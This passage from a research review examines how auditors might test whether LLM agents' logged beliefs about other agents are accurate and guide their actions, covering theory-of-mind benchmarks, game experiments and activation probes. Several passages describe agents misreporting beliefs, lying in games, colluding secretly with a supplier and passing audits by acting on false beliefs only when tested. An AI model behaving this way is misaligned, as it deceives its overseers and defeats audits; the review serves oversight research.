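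Yamin and colleagues prove that a tester who sees only stated beliefs, actions and true outcomes, and assumes nothing about what the agent wants, can test nothing beyond the two conditions. An agent meets both conditions exactly when its record could have come from a nearly rational agent that held the stated beliefs. "Nearly rational" is a broad category here that includes agents that choose partly at random, are cautious about uncertain preferences, or are reluctant to depart from a default.

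The tests were tried on four medical tasks: diagnosing structural heart disease and diabetes from real patient data, and finding the causes of fever and crying in simulated children. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All are now well behind the best models. Each could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, but most of the failures were small. Knowing the action as well as the stated belief reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, the failure was statistically detectable, but the action didn't improve predictions at all. On the second test, actions clearly moved in the right direction in nine combinations, and in six more the data were compatible with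 either a weak response or none. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition.

The models' probabilities were also less consistent with one another than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities. The probability of disease should equal the average of its probabilities in each subgroup of patients, weighted by how likely each subgroup is, but the LLMs' answers were often far from that average. Models that did well on the tests of belief and action didn't necessarily give consistent probabilities. An auditor who checks only whether the probabilities in a log add up is therefore not testing whether they guide the agent's actions.

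Passing both tests doesn't prove honesty either. Yamin and colleagues say that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass. It would have to act as though the false belief were true whenever it thought it might be tested.

### When the unknown is another agent's goal

In the medical tasks, θ is whether the patient is ill, and the data include the answer. For the purchasing agents, θ would be whether B secretly wants X to win. No file contains that, so the auditor can't run the first test on real orders. The auditor can still run the second test, because it needs only stated beliefs and actions. Across many orders, the auditor can check whether C asks for more quality reports as its stated probability that B favours X goes up.

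The auditor can supply the missing truth about B's goal by staging orders. Suppose the auditor instructs B to favour X in 100 staged orders and to minimise cost in another 100, with the same bids in both sets. Every time, A states a 5% probability that B favours X. But A backs B's choice in 70 of the rigged orders and only 20 of the honest ones. When A backs B, the order is rigged 78% of the time (70 of 90), and when A doesn't, 27% of the time (30 of 110). A's actions therefore reveal something about B's goal that A's statements leave out. An auditor would hope to find this sort of discrepancy, but it doesn't prove that A is lying. A may be responding to cues in B's messages that its stated probability doesn't reflect, and training can also distort the probabilities a model reports. Instructed favouritism may also differ from real favouritism, as it may in the staged orders used to train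 a probe.

Another option is to replace B's goal with something observable, such as B's next vote. In the medical tasks, a diagnosis can't change whether the patient was already ill, but C's request for a quality report may well change how B votes. If it does, C's action would carry information about the vote beyond C's stated belief, and even an honest C would fail the first test. The auditor could avoid this by hiding C's action from B until B has voted, or by asking C to predict B's vote separately for each action C might take.

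Differences in order size can also distort the results, because the tests assume that the value of an action depends only on the action and the unknown fact. C has more reason to request a quality report on an order worth 500,000 than on one worth 5,000, whatever it thinks of B. If B also favours X mostly on large orders, C's requests will correlate with B's goal simply because both vary with order size. The auditor would have to compare orders of similar value, which leaves fewer cases for each comparison.

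Finally, Yamin and colleagues kept belief and action separate, which a mandatory log would not do. C would see its own log entry when it voted. This could make C's votes more consistent with its stated beliefs, which might be a benefit, but it could also make C stick to a careless first guess about B. An auditor could measure the effect by having C vote on the same orders with and without the log. Experiments with games have already measured how far LLM agents act on what they say about other players.

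## What theory-of-mind benchmarks measure

Before regulators require agents to record other agents' goals, they need to know whether agents can infer those goals. Researchers have built dozens of benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with known answers) to measure theory of mind in LLMs, and recent models answer the classic questions almost perfectly. But most of those questions are about where a character thinks an object is. An auditor needs to know whether an agent can recognise another agent's hidden goal, act on it and report it honestly.

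### From a story to a score

In a typical item, Dana finds a closed tin labeled "tea" that is full of nails. She has never seen the tin before, and she reads the label. The correct answer to "What does she think is in the tin?" is "tea". If the test's writer replaces the tin with a clear glass jar and changes nothing else, Dana can see the nails, so the correct answer becomes "nails".

Researchers score a model by giving it a story, comparing its answer with the answer key, and reporting the percentage of items it gets right. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) describes the usual answer formats, including multiple choice, true or false, sentence completion and free text.

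A program that always repeats the label would score 100% on tins and 0% on jars. It would get 50% on a test with equal numbers of each, but would look perfect on a test with only tins. An auditor could build a similar pair from two orders in which B votes the same way on different evidence. In one, B votes for X, which is more expensive, after reading a report that Y's parts fail. In the other, B votes for X without any such report. An agent that writes "B favours X" with equal confidence both times is reacting only to the vote.

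### The dispute over early results

In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that LLMs had begun to pass false-belief tests. GPT-3.5 got 93% right, about the level of a nine-year-old child, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). In 2024 Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on a wider set of tests, including tests of false beliefs and misdirection.

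In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to Kosinski's examples that left the principles of theory of mind intact, and the models failed. Kosinski had argued that either the tests are valid and LLMs have theory of mind, or LLMs lack it and psychologists must rethink the tests. Ullman replied that even if the tests are valid, people should still be sceptical of a model that passes them.

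Shapira and colleagues then found that success often depended on shortcuts. Researchers compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues. Contamination was also a problem because the tests are probably in the models' training data, as Ackerman (2026) points out in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*.

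A wrong answer doesn't necessarily show that a model can't attribute beliefs, either. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container stories one step at a time to find out why models got them wrong. Often the models lacked a piece of common sense about seeing, and failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

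### What recent models score

Ackerman tested 28 LLMs, the newest from the Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 series. These are no longer the strongest models, so their scores probably understate what current ones can do. Six of the models correctly answered 99.7% of direct questions about a character's false belief without reasoning first. Even GPT-4o, from 2024, made no mistakes. Classic false-belief questions therefore no longer separate good models from mediocre ones.

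Ackerman's main test requires an action. The model is player A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. At the end of each story, one player has to name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that, A can tell another player what is in a container or ask about one, at a cost of half a point, or do nothing for free. Here are two of the cases in simplified form:

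- C puts a ball in the box. B leaves. C moves the ball to the bag and puts a banana in the box. B has to say what is in the box. B still thinks it is the ball, so A should pay half a point to tell B and gain a full one.
- C puts a brick in the box. A moves it to the bag and puts a stapler in the box. Only then does B leave. B already knows about the stapler, so A should do nothing.

Without written reasoning, every model older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on all the tasks. Later models that had shown some ability averaged 64% on pairs like this one, where always giving the same answer would score 50%. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, accuracy rose to 97%. The models could use the information when it was listed, but they had trouble extracting it from the story and choosing an action at once. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly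 perfect on every task. The ten human participants also did well on all of them. A certificate based on such a test would therefore have to state whether the model used written reasoning.

Models without reasoning were also poor at recognizing when they lacked information. Ackerman asked them about their own knowledge in stories where they had either seen everything or left the room too early to be sure. They were right only 61.5% of the time across both kinds of story. An agent with this weakness could log confident entries about events it had missed.

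*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark closest to such a log. Models read 895 short stories and write out what every relevant character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. In the paper's example, Alice puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob has left. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box and still be wrong about where Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would miss this error.

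The best model's F1 score for extracting the beliefs was 61.6%. Models did better when given a list of beliefs to label, for example as true or false and as private or shared, with a best accuracy of 86%. Their main difficulty was working out which characters had access to which facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists after Bawatneh and colleagues had checked its work on 21 hand-annotated stories, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements with Claude. Even so, an agent that can answer an auditor's question about B may be much less reliable at writing down everything relevant about B unprompted.

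### Predicting a partner and responding to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for LLMs are broken because they test only prediction. Researchers assume that a person who can predict what someone will do will also use that prediction. Riemer and colleagues say this assumption can't be made for LLMs, so they define one measure for predicting behavior and another for using the prediction.

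Literal theory of mind is about how far an agent's predictions are from what its partners actually do over *T* steps:

Literal loss = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

Here a₁ to a_T are the partners' actions, and â₁ to â_T are the predictions of them. The function φ extracts the features to compare, such as the actions themselves or the goals behind them, and D measures the distance between the actual and predicted features. In the experiments, the loss is the percentage of wrong predictions.

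Functional theory of mind is about how much reward the agent loses by failing to respond well to those particular partners:

Functional regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here r*ₜ is the reward that the best possible response would earn at step *t*, and rₜ is what the agent earns. Riemer and colleagues also calculate what the regret would have been if the agent had responded rationally to its own predictions. If this regret is low and the actual regret is high, the agent had good predictions but didn't use them.

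In the first experiment, an LLM played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win was worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best response to this partner scores 1 per round and random play scores 0 on average, so random play has an average regret of 1 per round.

| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
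|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 predicted its partner's move almost every time but still played about as badly as if it had chosen its own moves at random. A simple learning program, which keeps a table of past moves and rewards, lost almost nothing.

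Putting the prediction into the prompt didn't fix this. When Mixtral had to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, its regret was 0.64, no better than the 0.54 without that step. Riemer and colleagues then gave a newer model, Llama 3 70B, the partner's actual next move. Llama's regret was still 0.24 in rock-paper-scissors and 0.84 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the simple program's was 0.09. This result is the most troubling for auditing because even a perfectly accurate entry about another agent did not guarantee a sensible response.

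DeepSeek-R1 Distilled, the model trained to reason, had the opposite problem. It played slightly better than the simple program but predicted its partner's move correctly only 64% of the time, so an auditor who read its predictions would conclude that it didn't understand its partner. The pattern reversed in the prisoner's dilemma against a partner that copied its last move. There it predicted 89% of moves correctly but had a regret of 4.8 per round, compared with 0.25 for the simple program.

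Riemer and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that agents should play the game's equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit (for example, playing rock, paper and scissors in equal proportions). They accept this for closed systems containing only AI agents, but argue that people and weaker agents don't play optimally, and an agent that ignores this gives up reward. Another objection is that a little extra training would solve these games. They agree, but note that companies rarely retrain a model for each user, so deployed models have to adapt from the conversation alone.

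They also concede that literal theory of mind is enough for a system that only provides information and leaves the decision to someone else. A separate monitoring agent that reports on A, B and C for auditing could therefore do its job with good predictions alone, but C needs to act on its predictions because it votes.

One of their arguments counts against using explicit models as a test of competence. An agent can respond well to others without modeling them explicitly, and it can predict them perfectly from something that merely correlates with what they are considering. If so, regulators could require explicit models to help auditors, but they couldn't assume that agents without such models deal badly with others.

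Later work has taken up the distinction. *DialToM* (2026) builds a benchmark of conversations around it, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) covers what it calls the literal-functional gap. But the original experiments used models now very old, and newer ones do better. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 play rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at three different depths. GPT-5 scored higher than the human participants at every depth. As the depth increased, people did slightly worse, while GPT-5 improved.

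Sohail and colleagues also tested the effect of making a model predict before it acts, which is close to what a logging rule would require. In their inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when there is an inspection and shirking when there isn't. The models played the employee against a program that adapted to their choices. Having to predict the employer's move before choosing raised GPT-4.1's average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8, about the human level. It also raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin flip.

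Prediction probably helped by making the models vary their choices more. Without it, GPT-4.1 worked in only 5% of rounds and DeepSeek in 1%, a pattern that an adaptive employer could easily exploit. Groups of players that changed their choice more often tended to earn more. So if agents perform better once they have to log their views of one another, this doesn't show that the logs are accurate.

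### Tests that require coordination

A Schelling point is an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out to all of them. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, built a game around this idea. Two copies of the same model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win only if they pick the same word. In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what the players know about each other:

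| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It relates to both professions |
| The tailor knows about the surgeon, but the surgeon doesn't know about the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the tailor knows this |
| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

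Both players also know who knows what. The words stay the same throughout, so a model can't succeed every time by picking the word that best fits its own profession.

Fourteen models each played 90 games, covering ten scenarios, the three states of knowledge and three styles of prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly every game where at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most other models succeeded 20–30% of the time. They usually failed because the better-informed player didn't account for what the other didn't know. When neither knew, most models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew. With that instruction, they typically succeeded 10–30% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without it.

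The reasoning traces show why relying on written attributions is risky. Weaker models often wrote reasoning about the other player's knowledge that contradicted the prompt. Some models tracked both players' knowledge correctly and still picked the wrong word.

The test is a small pilot with no human comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the top score, but it also wrote the scenarios and judged the traces, which may have given it an advantage. The expected answers are also questionable. "Bicycle" comes first alphabetically, so two players who both chose the first word alphabetically would win without thinking about each other. Every model also played with a copy of itself, so success may require only the assumption that the other player thinks the same way.

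*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has longer tasks, set in a simulated house with two or more agents. Each agent has private information, can enter only some of the rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might have to put a bowl on a table and another to confirm that it is there. The second agent has to see the bowl or hear about it, so the first may have to use one of its messages. If a third agent must verify that the second one knows, the agents have to keep track of what they know about each other's knowledge.

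Juneja and colleagues measure functional theory of mind by whether the agents complete the task, and literal theory of mind by asking them at the end what the other agents know. They also run each candidate task with all private information revealed to every agent, and discard the task if the agents still fail. This removes tasks that are difficult only because of navigation or handling objects.

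On the hard set, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts. Gemini-Pro succeeded in 6.7% of single attempts but answered 63.3% of the belief questions correctly. The average across models on those questions was 45.0%. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to problems with sharing or tracking information. In one, an agent had information identifying the target cabinet but shared it only after its partners had put the object on the wrong one and used up their messages.

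Juneja and colleagues generated the hard tasks from examples that were mostly failures by recent models, so the zero is evidence that such tasks exist but doesn't measure how often agents fail at ordinary work. The published percentages are also consistent with 40 scored tasks in each set, far fewer than the 150 available. On the standard set, the gap was reversed for the two best models. Gemini-Pro completed 39.2% of attempts but answered only 27.5% of the belief questions correctly, while Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% and also answered 27.5% correctly. An agent can evidently coordinate better than its answers about other agents would suggest, as DeepSeek-R1 Distilled did in rock-paper-scissors.

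### Using a score in an audit

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) discusses several ways to check this. Scores on tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they shouldn't mainly reflect a different ability (discriminant validity). Theory-of-mind tests often fail the first check, since literal and functional scores can diverge in either direction. The evidence for discriminant validity is better. When Ackerman added irrelevant events to the stories, models without reasoning did about as well as before, but they did worse when the characters' knowledge changed more often, as one would expect if they were tracking who knew what.

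Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that many evaluations confuse performance on a task with the underlying ability. An auditor could mostly set this argument aside, because if C reliably identifies what B wants on realistic orders, it doesn't matter much whether C does so as a person would. But the test then has to resemble C's work closely, because without evidence of a general ability there is little reason to expect C to do as well on other tasks.

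The classic stories rely on rules about people that may not hold for AI agents, such as that someone who leaves the room doesn't see what happens there. An AI agent may miss a conversation and read the full transcript a second later, share its memory with another agent, or lose its memory of something it saw. It may also have instructions that nobody else can see. People usually act on what they believe, but the medical tests by Yamin and colleagues showed that LLMs' actions don't always match their stated beliefs. If C assumes that B is as consistent as a person, it may predict B badly. To test C's model of B, an auditor would need staged orders with agents like B, including some built on different models from C's.

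These tests also cover beliefs far better than goals. Ackerman's game tests whether a model treats opponents differently from teammates, but the rules specify who is on which side. C isn't given this information and has to work out from bids, votes and messages whether B is secretly working for X. Hidden-role games, in which some players secretly work against the rest, come closer to C's situation.

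A high score isn't evidence of honesty either. In Ackerman's game, a player can lie to an opponent who is about to give a correct answer. Models with reasoning were much better than those without it at working out when a lie would help them. They also told more lies, although the newest versions lied less than earlier ones. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would make someone else believe something false. Its published comparisons imply success rates of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people and 36% for Claude Opus 4.1. The skill that lets A record B's goal accurately would also help A write a false entry that C or the auditor would believe.

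A benchmark could still show how often a specific version of a model, with specific settings and a specific form for recording other agents' goals, identifies those goals correctly in staged cases. It could also show whether the model's entries change when the evidence does, and how often the model then acts sensibly. It couldn't show that a particular entry reflects what the agent believed, or that the agent used the entry.

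Knowing honest agents' error rate would help an auditor interpret mistakes. If rigged orders are rare, most wrong entries will be honest mistakes. But suppose honest agents name the wrong goal in 5% of entries, and A gets B's goal wrong in 5 of 20. The auditor then has a reason to look closer, because an honest agent would make at least that many mistakes in 20 entries only about once in 400 times. This assumes the mistakes are independent. If all 20 orders contain the same confusing quality report, an honest A could easily make the same mistake five times.

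## Whether agents act on their models of others

C's log entry about B can be accurate and still have no effect on C's vote. Researchers have looked for this problem in games, where they know the payoffs and often control the opponent, so they can calculate the best action and compare it with the model's. Some have also compared a model's description of its opponent with what its activations encode.

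Suppose C must decide, before B votes, whether to refer an order to a manager. A referral costs the company 1,000 in delay, but the manager always picks the better bid, which on these orders is Y's. If C lets the order through, A backs whatever B chooses, and a vote for X costs the company an extra 7,000. The company's losses are:

| | B votes for X | B votes for Y |
|---|---|---|
| C refers the order | 1,000 | 1,000 |
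| C lets it through | 7,000 | 0 |

C logs a 70% chance that B will vote for X, and B did so on 70 of the last 100 similar orders. Letting the order through has an expected cost of 0.7 × 7,000 = 4,900, so C's best response (the action with the best expected result given its belief) is to refer it. That holds for any probability above one in seven. If C lets the order through anyway, its logged belief is right, but its action doesn't follow from that belief, and the expected regret is 3,900.

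### Comparing answers, activations and actions

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu measured all three in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*. They used three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, because they needed access to the activations. The models played three games:

- In repeated two-by-two games, the model and its opponent each choose A or B. The opponent picks each action with a fixed probability, which the model has to work out from past rounds.
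- In a version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
- In The Chameleon, three of four players know a secret word. The fourth, the chameleon, has to bluff. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they all vote on who the chameleon is.

The researchers recorded the model's activations just before it acted and used linear probes to decode the hidden facts. They also gave the model the same prompt with a question added at the end, such as which card an opponent probably held.

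The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five comparisons: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of the two-by-two game, an opponent's card and the chameleon's identity. In some cases the answers were barely better than always guessing the most common value. The exception was the secret word, which the models named more accurately than the probe did. Sobotka and colleagues couldn't use an ordinary trained probe for the words, so they measured how closely the activations matched the model's own representation of each candidate word. The probe may have done worse here because this method is weaker than a trained probe.

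A probe might also do the inference itself, using facts that the activations copy from the prompt. To test this, the researchers trained the same kind of linear predictor directly on the payoffs, past actions and other facts in Llama's prompt. It did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or the opponent's type, while the probe did well above chance, so Llama must have done some of the inference. For the opponent's strategy, however, the predictor was almost as good as the probe, because the strategy is close to the frequency of past moves. An auditor who wants to know how often B votes for X can count B's votes without looking inside C.

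The comparison with the models' answers is also a little unfair. For the two-by-two games, the researchers had 2,600 labelled games to train each probe on, but they gave the models no practice at answering the questions.

The models' beliefs became less coherent as the games went on. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule required. At first, internal beliefs followed the rule better than stated ones. But for internal beliefs, the correlation between actual and required changes fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the two-by-two games and by the third turn of the other two games. The changes also became smaller than the rule required.

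This could matter a lot for a long-running agent. In the earlier example, C should multiply its odds that B favours X by 4.5 each time B votes for X when X is more expensive, which raises the probability from 10% to 91% after three votes. If C adjusted the logarithm of the odds by only half as much as it should, the probability would reach only 51% after three votes. An auditor could detect this error by recalculating C's probabilities from the same votes.

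### How much the beliefs affected the actions

For the two-by-two games, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to each decoded belief and compared it with the model's own play. The best response had a higher expected payoff in about 95% of games. Llama's play was 34.4% of the way from random play to the best possible play, and acting on its decoded beliefs would have closed 96.2% of the remaining distance. Acting on the models' stated beliefs would also have helped. This is strong evidence of a gap between these models' beliefs and their actions.

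The 95% figure doesn't show how large the mistakes were, because a model that chose the better action with 99% probability would still count as having room to improve. But the researchers reached the same conclusion when they counted only each model's most likely action. They also drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the paper's example prompt, action A earns 4.2 or 4.4 points and action B earns 9.6 or 7.9. A model that picks A there has made a more basic mistake than failing to use its model of the opponent. But even if all the games where one action is always better were among the 95%, about nine in ten of the other games would have to be as well.

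Part of the problem was that the models preferred the letter A. When the best response was labelled A, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but they gave much less to a best response labelled B. They still preferred A when the researchers listed the actions in the opposite order. An auditor could run a similar check by swapping the suppliers' names and rerunning the order.

The researchers tested whether the decoded beliefs caused the actions by steering, which means adding numbers to a model's activations while it runs. For example, they pushed the activations in the direction that the probe associated with a stronger card in the opponent's hand, then checked whether the model's actions moved towards what it did when the opponent really had such a card. Steering worked in about 70% of trials in the two-by-two games, where chance is 50%, but it was no better than chance for gpt-oss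 in poker or for any of the models in The Chameleon.

The model may hold the right belief but be bad at acting on it, or its actions may depend on a more complicated representation that the probe only partly captures. Sobotka and colleagues leave this open. Since an internal belief is only what a probe can decode, finding "B favours X" in C's activations wouldn't show that C had used it.

The researchers also wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt, which is similar to having an agent read its own log before it acts. The models' actions changed a lot and their preference for the letter A weakened, but their payoffs didn't consistently improve. A logging rule could therefore change agents' votes without improving them.

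Whether an agent acts on a belief may depend on who wrote the belief. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) used the trust game, in which one player receives $10 and sends some of it to another. The amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to return. The researchers asked LLMs how traits such as age or openness would affect the amount people send, then had the LLMs play 50 characters with different traits. These beliefs were about the characters the LLMs were playing, so the experiment bears only indirectly on models of other agents.

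With Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation between the stated ranking and the actual one was 0.50. It rose to 0.80 when the researchers put the model's own beliefs in the prompt. When they used slightly altered beliefs instead, the correlation between those beliefs and the model's behaviour was only 0.30. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B also followed its own beliefs more closely when the prompt included them, but for Gemma 2 27B the correlation fell from 0.40 to about zero. An agent might similarly follow an entry it wrote itself more closely than a correction from the company.

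Mannekote and colleagues also asked the models to predict their own transfers to partners that always returned the same amount. The errors generally grew as the models predicted further ahead, from one round to six. If C logs its plans for dealing with B, they are probably more reliable for this afternoon's vote than for next month's.

Agents can also choose a strategy that fits their instructions without fully acting on it. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told agents to be greedy, fair or selfless when dividing $10. The agents almost always picked a strategy whose label fitted the instruction, but the greedy and selfless ones didn't divide the money as unequally as the researchers expected. Auditors should therefore check the amounts as well as the strategy labels.

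### Does identifying the opponent lead to better play?

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, tracked a model's view of its opponent through the model's reasoning trace. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, played 250 games of a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that followed one of five fixed rules. The model saw the last ten rounds. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 and the other got nothing.

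After each sentence of the trace, the researchers cut off the text and made the model answer two multiple-choice questions: what kind of opponent it faced, and whether it would cooperate or defect. They took the probabilities of the answers as its belief and its planned action. These are stated beliefs, unlike the ones that Sobotka and colleagues decoded with trained probes. By the end of the trace, the averages were:

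| Opponent's rule | Opponent correctly identified | Probability of the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 96% | 94% |
| Always cooperate | 88% | 83% |
| Copy the model's last move (tit for tat) | 51% | 35% |
| Choose at random | 26% | 87% |
| Cooperate until the model defects, then always defect (grim) | 21% | 88% |

The model usually failed to recognise the random opponent but played well against it, because defecting is the best reply to random moves and the model tended to defect when unsure. Defecting is also the best reply to the grim opponent once the model has provoked it, so a high score per round can hide an earlier mistake that lost the model many points.

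Correct identification mattered most against tit for tat, where the best policy is to cooperate. When the model recognised this opponent, it tended to cooperate. Often it didn't recognise it, because its own defections had led the opponent to defect, and after several rounds of mutual defection the opponent looked much like one that always defects. C could make the same mistake about B if B were only reacting to C's votes. Some errors were unavoidable, since different rules can produce the same ten rounds.

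Reasoning lowered the model's probability of choosing the best action against tit for tat from 71% to 35%. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong opponent, it had identified the right one earlier in the trace. An auditor who searched those traces for a correct statement about the opponent would usually find one, even though the model had abandoned it before acting.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a tool that translates a model's activations into words the model is close to producing. In about 74% of rounds, the tool's output included words such as "exploit" that never appeared in the trace. This suggests that the model was processing an idea it didn't write down, though it doesn't show that the idea affected its choice.

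The model's beliefs about its opponent generally settled before its choice of action did, and in most conditions more accurate beliefs went with better actions. So it seems to have used its view of the opponent more than Llama and the others did in the two-by-two games. One likely reason is that it could reason in writing before acting, while those models had to answer with a single letter.

But Sobotka and colleagues also found that models could play well without identifying their opponent's type well. In the version of the game where the type was hardest to decode, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%. The researchers suggest that the models may have responded directly to the past moves and the payoffs, without working out the type at all, which Riemer and colleagues had argued is possible.

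### Results from newer models

The opponents in the two-by-two games and the prisoner's dilemma couldn't learn, and the models were fairly small. Newer models seem better at acting on their beliefs, although the studies below don't include the strongest current models.

Sobotka and colleagues ran the tests that don't require activations on three closed models. For GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning first, acting on its own stated beliefs would have raised the payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games. This rose to 28.1% with three actions, so the gap between beliefs and actions returned when the game became slightly harder. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, stated more accurate beliefs in almost all the games and showed little preference for particular letters. Their beliefs still became less coherent over time, but more slowly.

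*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) presents games designed so that each depth of reasoning about the opponent leads to a different choice. In one, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other also gets a bonus of 24. A player who ignores the other asks for 70, one who expects the other to ask for 70 asks for 68, one who expects 68 asks for 66, and so on.

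The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. When they told the models how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models' choices nearly always followed from the expectations in their traces. Claude often stopped one step short when predicting the opponent's move, but then gave the correct reply to the move it had wrongly predicted.

When the models had to infer the opponent's reasoning depth from 30 past moves, they did much worse in some games than in others. They usually identified the deepest reasoner correctly but often failed to act on that belief. They should have expected it to ask for 52 and so asked for 50, which would have earned them 74 with the bonus. In 64 of 80 trials, they asked for 70 instead.

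Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested GPT-5.4 in hide-and-seek against programs that learn from its moves. Each player picks one of two options. The seeker wins if the picks match, and the hider wins if they differ. From the history of play alone, GPT-5.4 was poor at estimating how likely its opponent thought GPT-5.4 was to pick each option. Its squared error was more than twice that of always answering 50%.

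Yet GPT-5.4 chose better when the researchers gave it its opponent's actual beliefs. On 54 decisions, it chose the best action 96.3% of the time with those beliefs, compared with 66.7% when it relied on its own estimates. It did much worse with shuffled beliefs than with correct ones, so the content of the beliefs mattered. Llama 3 70B, by contrast, still played badly when Riemer and colleagues told it the opponent's next move. If the GPT-5.4 result holds in more realistic settings, auditors of newer agents may need to worry more about wrong entries in an agent's model of others than about entries the agent doesn't use.

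Having to write a prediction before acting had mixed effects. In live games without reasoning, it earned GPT-5.4 about 9 more points per 50-round match as the hider but made no clear difference when the model played the seeker. The older Qwen2.5-32B lost about 27 points as the seeker against an opponent with a very simple rule, though the runs being compared also differed in other settings. Xie and colleagues also trained a small model whose predictions and actions were consistent with each other more than 99% of the time, but its predictions were worse than a constant guess, so an auditor could find its log coherent even though the predictions were poor.

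Other research is more encouraging about stated beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) studies decisions that depend on an unknown yes-or-no fact, and finds that models' stated probabilities measure their beliefs relatively well, especially for highly capable models. Yamin and colleagues also found mostly small discrepancies in their tests. GPT-5.4's poor results suggest that beliefs about an opponent that keeps adapting are harder to get right.

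### Telling three faults apart

In the referral example, C could let too many orders through for three reasons. The table is based on the assumptions that B votes for X 70% of the time and that C's goal is the lowest cost.

| Fault | Chance of a vote for X in C's log | Chance decoded from C's activations | What C does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | 5% | 5% | Lets the order through, as its belief implies |
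| Unused model | 70% | 70% | Lets the order through, although its belief implies a referral |
| Misreported model | 5% | 70% | May refer the order or let it through |

The auditor can start by comparing C's log with B's votes. One vote is not enough, because B votes for Y three times in ten. But if C logs a 5% chance that B will vote for X on each of 100 similar orders, and B votes for X on 70 of them, the log is plainly wrong.

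If the log is right and C still lets the orders through, C isn't acting on what it wrote. The auditor can confirm this by rerunning the orders with the entry changed to 5%, as in the earlier test of A and C.

A wrong log could mean that C has a wrong model of B or that it misreported a correct one. If C logs 5%, well below the one-in-seven threshold, but still refers most of the orders, its actions suggest that it has information about B that it left out of the log. If C lets the orders through, the auditor can't tell from the log and the votes which fault occurred, and would need a probe trained on staged orders in which the auditor controls how B votes. If the probe decodes 5%, C probably has the wrong model. If it decodes 70%, the information was available to C and C didn't report it.

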